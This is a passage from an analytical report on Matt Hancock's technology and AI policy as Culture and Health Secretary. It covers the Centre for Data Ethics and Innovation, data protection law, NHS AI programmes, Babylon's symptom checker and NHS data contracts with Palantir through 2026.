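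But he didn't think a statutory footing would make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice, because his board would act independently anyway. Its members were independent people, and now included Croft, who had questioned Hancock about the centre, and Robert Winston, a pioneer of fertility treatment.

The centre did the work ministers had commissioned. In February 2020 it published a review of online targeting, in which it recommended that the planned online safety regulator also oversee the systems that select what people see. That November, in a review of bias in algorithms, it recommended a legal duty on public bodies to be open about the algorithms they use in significant decisions about people. The government responded in 2021 with a standard for publishing this information, but did not make it a legal duty. In 2024 it required its own departments to use the standard. This is a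 reasonable record for a small advisory body, but because Taylor lacked powers, ministers could adopt the idea without the legal duty.

The centre never became a statutory body. Its board's terms ended in September 2023, and ministers did not appoint a new one. By then the centre was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024, according to PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024). Taylor may have been right that a statute would not have changed the centre's advice. But it would have made the centre harder to dissolve, because ministers would have had to ask Parliament before removing its board, as with the HFEA, which has outlasted nine prime ministers.

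Ethical guidance for civil servants was also voluntary. In May 2016, as Minister for the Cabinet Office, Hancock launched a Data Science Ethical Framework, which advised officials to start with a clear public benefit and use the least intrusive data necessary. DCMS replaced it in June 2018 with a broader Data Ethics Framework.

### The Data Protection Act

Personal data got binding law largely because the European Union required it. EU governments had agreed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it would apply in the UK from 25 May 2018 regardless of Hancock's views. The Data Protection Act 2018, which became law two days earlier, filled in the details that the GDPR left to each country and added rules for the police and intelligence services. The UK also already had a regulator to enforce the law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which could now fine a company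 up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

Some of the new rules applied directly to AI. The GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone that had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. There were exceptions if the decision was necessary for a contract, if the person had explicitly consented or if another law allowed it. Even then, if a computer rejected someone's online loan application, they could ask for a human to review it. Where another law allowed the automated decision, the Act required the organisation to tell the person in writing, and they then had a month to ask for a new decision.

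In its consultation on the centre, DCMS wrote that organisations would now have to notify people "when an automated decision has been made". This made the rule sound broader than it was. It did not apply if, for example, a bank employee rejected a loan after seriously considering a computer's score rather than just approving the result. Much of the AI that worried people in 2018 worked this way, including software that scored suspects for the police. General data protection rules still applied to those systems, but the right to a human decision did not. The binding law therefore left a large gap in the area that Hancock had given to an advisory body. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since weakened the rule by letting organisations make most significant decisions by computer alone if they provide safeguards, such as a chance to contest the result. It keeps the stricter limits mainly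 for sensitive data.

The Act was also less strict with the government than with companies. It lets ministers write a framework for how public bodies handle personal data. Officials must have regard to this framework, and the ICO and the courts must take it into account where it is relevant. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, objected to these powers. The ICO and the courts don't have to follow the framework, so ministers could not use it to cancel people's rights. But it is odd for the government to write some of the guidance that the ICO must consider when judging whether the government has broken the law.

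### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, while the bill was in the Commons, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge. The ICO had to wait several days for a warrant to search the company's London offices. In April Hancock met Facebook executives and told them their data practices were "nowhere near" good enough. He said afterwards that social media companies were "not above the law", the Jersey Evening Post reported.

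He followed this with legislation. The government amended the bill so that the ICO could demand information within 24 hours in urgent cases and carry out some inspections without warning. It also made it a crime to destroy or falsify evidence the ICO had asked for. The scandal predated the new penalties, so in October the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the previous law. Under the new law, the maximum would have been about $1.6 billion, based on Facebook's 2017 revenue.

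This was Hancock's firmest action on technology as Culture Secretary. It also weakens the argument that the centre had to wait for time in Parliament, because ministers had a suitable bill in front of them and showed that they could amend it within weeks. Jones told Taylor that he had tried to use the same bill to put the centre on a statutory footing and "failed miserably". Ministers might still have had good reasons to wait, since they had not yet consulted on what the centre should do.

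### Online safety and the meeting with Zuckerberg

The government first took a mostly voluntary approach to online safety. In October 2017 Karen Bradley published the Internet Safety Strategy green paper, which proposed a code of practice for social media companies, a levy to fund safety work and yearly reports on how those companies handled complaints. In January 2018 DCMS published the Digital Charter, a programme of work to agree "norms and rules" for the online world. The manifesto had described the charter as a framework backed by law, but this version created no duties for companies. A later version said that a regulatory framework for harmful content would follow.

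Hancock announced on 20 May 2018 that the government would legislate on online safety. He said on television that he had been persuaded partly because only four of the 14 companies he invited to talks had turned up. So he was willing to give up on voluntary methods when he could name the harm and the companies would not cooperate. He never set a similar test for AI, and nobody had said how many companies would have to ignore the centre's standards, or how much harm they would have to do, before the government made those standards compulsory.

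The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, more than five years after Hancock's announcement, so the data law was the only binding law he completed as Culture Secretary.

In the same week as the announcement, Hancock met Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, at the VivaTech conference in Paris. The minutes became public two and a half years later, in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Revealed* (2020). DCMS had taken a year to acknowledge that it held any notes, and released them only after the ICO ordered it to. Zuckerberg complained of an "anti-tech UK government" and joked that the UK was one of two countries he would not visit. The Bureau reported that he had threatened to withdraw investment from the UK, while the Herald said he had considered investing elsewhere in Europe.

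Hancock offered Zuckerberg "a new beginning". He said the government would move from "threatening regulation" to working together, so that legislation would be "proportionate and innovation-friendly". He also wanted to be able to say that he had Facebook's support "at the highest level". Zuckerberg was refusing at the time to give evidence to a Commons committee, and Hancock had publicly criticised him for it a few days before the meeting. Civil servants had to assure Zuckerberg beforehand that Hancock would not simply demand that he appear.

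The minutes are embarrassing for Hancock, but they don't show that he abandoned the law. He was still talking about legislation, and ministers normally consult the companies they plan to regulate. He did offer Facebook influence over how strict the law would be, days after telling the public that companies had left him no choice but to legislate. In June he met Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of policy and communications, who thanked him afterwards for his thoughts on "sensible co-regulation".

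Hancock left DCMS the next month, before he had to decide how much Facebook could help to write the law. In April 2019 Wright and the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, proposed an independent regulator and a legal duty of care towards users. Their proposal was tougher than anything Hancock had offered Zuckerberg in Paris.

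## Did Hancock follow the same approach to AI as Health Secretary?

In December 2017, seven months before he became Health Secretary, Hancock told the Lords committee how the NHS should adopt AI. Viscount Ridley had asked how the government would put the health service at the forefront of AI without underselling access to patient data. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Hancock replied that the best way to spread a technology was "to demonstrate it through objective clinical results". He said that if clinicians showed that a new use of data saved lives, the idea would spread "like wildfire", but ministers who tried to drive one piece of technology from the top would struggle. He saw their job as providing "the structure and the permission", with "privacy front of mind". When Ridley mentioned criticism that the NHS was slow to innovate, Hancock said he did not think the government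 had solved the problem at all.

As Health Secretary, Hancock mostly kept to this approach in the programmes he set up. He departed from it most clearly when he praised one company, Babylon.

### The code of conduct

On 5 September 2018, two months after Hancock arrived, the health department published a code of conduct for companies selling AI and other data-driven technology to the NHS. A junior minister, Lord O'Shaughnessy, launched it. The UK government's *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology* (2018) said the code would protect patient data and get the NHS and taxpayers "a good deal", the part of Ridley's question that Hancock had left unanswered.

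Under the code's ten principles, suppliers had to understand their users, define the result they wanted, handle data lawfully and fairly, use open standards and build in security. They also had to be open about the limits of their data and algorithms, and show how they would validate an algorithm's performance. In the version listed in SCL's *Updated Code of Conduct for use of AI in NHS systems published*, the eighth principle was to "generate evidence of effectiveness for the intended use and value for money", which was close to Hancock's own test.

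But the code was voluntary, with a government promise to look at enforcing its standards later, according to Pinsent Masons' *Code on data-driven health technologies developed in the UK*. Companies still had to obey the laws on personal data and medical devices, and the code was not always a reliable guide to them. For example, its guidance to suppliers was that transparent algorithms would satisfy "the right to explanation" in article 12 of the GDPR. Article 12 is about giving people information clearly, and lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to have individual decisions explained.

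Hancock's own emphasis had shifted a little by November. In *Putting innovation at the forefront of healthcare*, Hancock (2018) wrote that laws and codes were important "but not at the expense of innovations which can save and transform lives". He also promised that technology providers would never compromise patients' privacy, but did not say what should happen if innovation and privacy conflicted.

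In February 2019 the department published a revised version of the code, and Computer Weekly reported that Hancock called it "a gold-standard set of rules". SCL pointed out that the press release presented it as a new code, although officials had mainly shortened and reordered the old one. *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a British paper on the ethics of medical AI, called the code a world first and said it had been broadly well received. It also warned that principles were not enough, because developers from a technology background needed help to show they were following them.

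The department replaced the code in January 2021 with a guide containing twelve principles, according to Covington's *UK's Department of Health and Social Care publishes updated guidance* (2021). Suppliers felt more pressure from criteria that NHS buyers began to use at about the same time, which covered clinical safety, data protection, security and ease of use. The criteria did not cover whether a product improved patients' health. Separate standards did, but they were voluntary, so the requirement closest to Hancock's test remained one of the easiest for suppliers to ignore.

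### Staff, NHSX and the AI Lab

Clinicians can only judge results if they understand the technology. The Topol Review, which Hancock's predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, had commissioned from the American cardiologist Eric Topol, addressed this need. Published in February 2019, it predicted that within 20 years 90% of NHS jobs would require some digital skills. It recommended that universities make genomics, data analysis and AI prominent in the training of health professionals, and that the NHS create more posts that gave clinicians and scientists dedicated time to work with universities and companies on new technology. A fellowship scheme named after Topol soon began paying for some clinicians to do this.

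The review also recommended that staff evaluate new products using real-world evidence, as Hancock wanted. Its best-known figure, that saving one minute per appointment would free 5.7 million hours of GPs' time a year, was weaker because it multiplied a hypothetical minute by the number of appointments without showing that any product saves that minute.

The same month, Hancock announced NHSX, a unit to set technology policy and standards for the NHS in England. It opened that July under Matthew Gould, who had been a senior official at DCMS. Like the Office for AI, it was a joint unit with no separate legal status, shared between the health department and the NHS's national leadership. Setting common standards so that hospitals could choose products that worked together was a good example of "structure and permission".

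NHSX took the opposite approach with its best-known product, a contact-tracing app built in spring 2020 that stored data centrally. Hancock promoted it as an important part of the way out of lockdown. In a trial on the Isle of Wight, the app detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones, whose software restricted what the app could do in the background. In June the government abandoned it for a design by Apple and Google that kept most of the data on people's phones. The app was not AI, but its failure fits what Hancock had told the Lords about driving one product from the top.

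In August 2019 Hancock and the new prime minister, Boris Johnson, promised £250 million for an NHS AI Lab within NHSX. The largest part, £140 million, was for awards to companies and researchers, from early development to trials in working hospitals. The lab also funded a national database of chest scans from COVID-19 patients, an ethics programme and work with regulators. *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation*, a review for medical imaging staff in Europe, says the ethics programme supported research to turn ethical principles into practice. One project designed an assessment of possible harms, which researchers were to complete before they could use the scans.

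This part of Hancock's programme best matched his evidence to the Lords, because it paid for trials that might persuade clinicians. By June 2023 the government had invested £123 million in 86 technologies, including Brainomix's software for reading brain scans after a stroke. Ministers said an early analysis linked the software to a rise from 16% to 48% in the share of patients who recovered with little or no disability. That would be an unusually large effect, and an early comparison of this kind cannot show how much of it came from the software rather than from other improvements in stroke care.

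A review led by Laura Wade-Gery, a former retail executive, concluded in November 2021 that too many organisations shared responsibility for NHS technology. NHSX and the AI Lab moved into NHS England, the body that runs the health service, in early 2022. In March 2025 ministers announced that they would abolish NHS England.

### Babylon

Babylon was a London company that offered video appointments with doctors and an AI "symptom checker", which asked users about their symptoms and suggested possible causes and next steps. Its GP at Hand service was an NHS practice that was free to use, but patients had to leave their existing GP to join. Babylon also sold private appointments.

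Hancock was a GP at Hand patient. In September 2018 he visited Babylon's offices and told the Telegraph that the service was "revolutionary" and that he wanted it "available to all, not based on their postcode" (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2019). According to SourceMaterial's *Health company favoured by Hancock linked to Tory donors*, he told staff that he wanted to help it expand "so loads of companies can come do what Babylon are doing". But Babylon was the only company he praised in this way, and he ran the service that paid it.

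On 28 November 2018 the Evening Standard, edited by Hancock's former boss George Osborne, ran an interview with him in a Babylon-sponsored health supplement. "I've become known for using this GP at Hand app," he said, and a list of the apps on his phone included Babylon's. HuffPost UK's *Matt Hancock Accused Of Breaking Ministerial Code Over Private Health Firm Endorsement* reported that the original article prominently displayed the company's logo. Clarke (2018) called the feature a "puff piece" in *Why Matt Hancock’s promotion of Babylon worries doctors*, on the BMJ's blog. GP leaders had already said they "cannot have confidence" in Hancock if he kept publicly supporting Babylon, according to Pulse's *Labour Party complains to Prime Minister about Matt Hancock’s Babylon links*.

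Justin Madders, Labour's shadow health minister, asked Theresa May to investigate. He cited a rule in the ministerial code against associating with outside organisations whose aims might conflict with government policy, and said promoting "pay-for-access" products undermined a free NHS. He also cited a rule against supporting organisations that depended even partly on government funding, and asked whether Hancock had received any gift or payment for the interview.

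The health department replied that Hancock "holds no portfolio for any particular company" and regularly championed many technologies. BBC News' *Health Secretary Matt Hancock accused of breaking ethics rules* reported that he had not known about the sponsorship. The newspaper confirmed this, saying it did not normally discuss branding with interviewees and had kept full editorial control.

The complaint was only partly convincing. The supplement's sponsorship was not Hancock's fault, and Madders produced no evidence of a payment. GP at Hand was free to NHS patients, although the app also advertised a private service at £9.99 a month. The rule on government funding, read literally, might forbid a health secretary from praising any GP practice. Hancock was not found to have breached the rules. But he had already endorsed Babylon in the Telegraph, where there was no confusion about sponsors.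 The better objection was that he wanted everyone to have a service whose benefits nobody had established.

The Lords committee had heard as much in 2017 from Hugh Harvey, a doctor who had run Babylon's regulatory department. He called its technology "very safe and effective" for people who could use a mobile phone and read English, but said that whether it improved patients' health or reduced the burden on the NHS "has yet to be seen". At the same session, Martin Severs of NHS Digital described what better evidence might look like. He said three universities had evaluated the telephone version of the NHS's own triage system and put the risk of sending a patient to care that was not urgent enough at 0.034%.

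Babylon had nothing comparable. In June 2018 it said that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for trainee GPs, against an average pass mark of 72%. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong examined the company's study in *The Lancet* that November. They noted that doctors, not patients, had entered the symptoms, and concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in realistic conditions and that it might do significantly worse.

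David Watkins, a cancer doctor, had been posting the checker's mistakes online for years. In one widely reported example from 2019, the app suggested a panic attack to a woman with chest pain and nausea, but a possible heart attack to a man of the same age with the same symptoms. In 2020 Babylon called Watkins a "troll" but admitted he had found about 20 genuine errors. That December the medicines and devices regulator told him that his concerns were valid and that it shared them. At the time, a company could certify its own symptom checker in the lowest risk class without an outside inspection.

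Another objection was financial. The NHS pays practices mainly by the number of patients they register, so a practice that attracts healthy young adults can receive more than their care costs. SourceMaterial reported that an independent evaluation by Ipsos MORI in May 2019 found that the NHS "may be overcompensating" GP at Hand.

Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. It lost a lot of money, much of it in the United States, and a rescue failed in August 2023. The American business went bankrupt and the UK business went into administration. Another digital health company, eMed, bought the UK business for a reported £500,000 and kept GP at Hand open. The collapse shows the risk of a minister attaching a national ambition to one start-up, though it does not prove that the symptom checker was unsafe.

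### The COVID-19 data store

In March 2020 the NHS needed to know which hospitals were about to run out of beds, ventilators and staff, but the information was scattered across hundreds of organisations. Hancock's department used regulations from 2002 to issue notices requiring NHS bodies, GPs and councils to share confidential patient information for work on the pandemic. The notices set aside the ordinary duty of medical confidentiality for that purpose, though data protection law still applied. Ministers extended the notices several times, and they expired in June 2022.

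NHS England and NHSX built a central data store with several technology companies. Palantir, an American company that had worked for intelligence and defence agencies, supplied its Foundry software, which combined data from different sources and displayed it to planners. Faculty, a London AI company that had worked for the Vote Leave campaign, used the data to forecast hospital admissions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) reported that the data included occupancy, emergency capacity and how long COVID-19 patients stayed in hospital.

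There was a good case for moving quickly, because a normal tender takes months and in March 2020 a forecast that arrived in the summer would have been useless. Palantir charged £1 for its first contract. NHS England kept legal control of the data. Palantir was a "data processor", so it could not use the data for wider purposes without the NHS's permission, as Robotics Law Journal (2021) explained. Patient-level records were pseudonymised, meaning codes replaced names and other direct identifiers.

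The secrecy was harder to defend, because publishing a contract takes little time. The government released the contracts only in June 2020, after the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove threatened to sue. Faculty's deal was worth more than £1 million. The campaigners found that its original terms gave the company intellectual property rights from the work, and government lawyers said a later amendment had corrected this. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021) showed that Palantir had been courting NHS chiefs since summer 2019, before the pandemic.

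In December 2020 NHS England gave Palantir a new two-year contract worth £23 million. *Government faces legal action over £23m deal involving patient data* (Dyer, 2021) reported that openDemocracy sued in February 2021, claiming that NHS England had not assessed the risks to patients' data as required. The NHS answered that it had completed an assessment in April 2020 and would publish an update. Campaigners quoted in Healthcare IT News' *NHS issued legal challenge over contract with Palantir* said that the new contract also covered Brexit and "general business planning".

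By then the argument from speed was much weaker, because the NHS had had nine months to consult people about what should come next. It could hardly have switched off the system that winter, when the second wave was severe and vaccinations had just begun, but it could have signed a shorter contract while it consulted.

The case ended without a judgment. In March 2021 the government promised not to extend Palantir's work beyond COVID-19 without consulting the public, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *openDemocracy sues UK govt. over secretive £23m NHS data deal with Palantir*. Computer Weekly's headline, *Privacy campaigners hail legal victory over Hancock and Palantir*, named Hancock, although NHS England had awarded the contract. Hancock himself was responsible for the notices and for a department that twice became more open only under threat of a court case.

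### From £1 to £330 million

Palantir's emergency work gave it a strong position when the NHS wanted a permanent system. In June 2023, before choosing a supplier for the new Federated Data Platform, NHS England paid Palantir about £25 million to keep its existing work running and prepare to move it to the new platform. That November, a consortium led by Palantir won the platform contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years. Ministers have since stressed that this was an open competition with several assessors. That answers the charge of a secret deal, but the assessors could not remove the advantage Palantir had because the NHS already used its software.

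Hancock did not make that decision, as he had left office more than two years earlier. Later governments also took a more centralised approach than the one he had described to the Lords. In February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts* (2026), the health minister Baroness Merron said the programme was on track to support adoption by 85% of NHS trusts by March.

Privacy remained a problem. In June 2026 another health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, apologised because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on patient confidentiality, incorrect information about who could access the platform. According to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026), she said the error was in the documents and had not affected the access controls. In July, Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*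 reported that the Commons health committee had urged the government to find another system by the spring, "in the interest of public confidence".

Ministers could have used a break clause in February 2027. A review found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until 2029, calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026) reported that a new tender would begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

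Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Good Law Project celebrated the end date in *WIN* (2026), while Hegarty, writing for Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), complained that ministers could have ended the deal already. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". Imperial College London is leading an independent review of the platform, but the final report is not due until 2029, when the NHS should be finalising its choice of a replacement.
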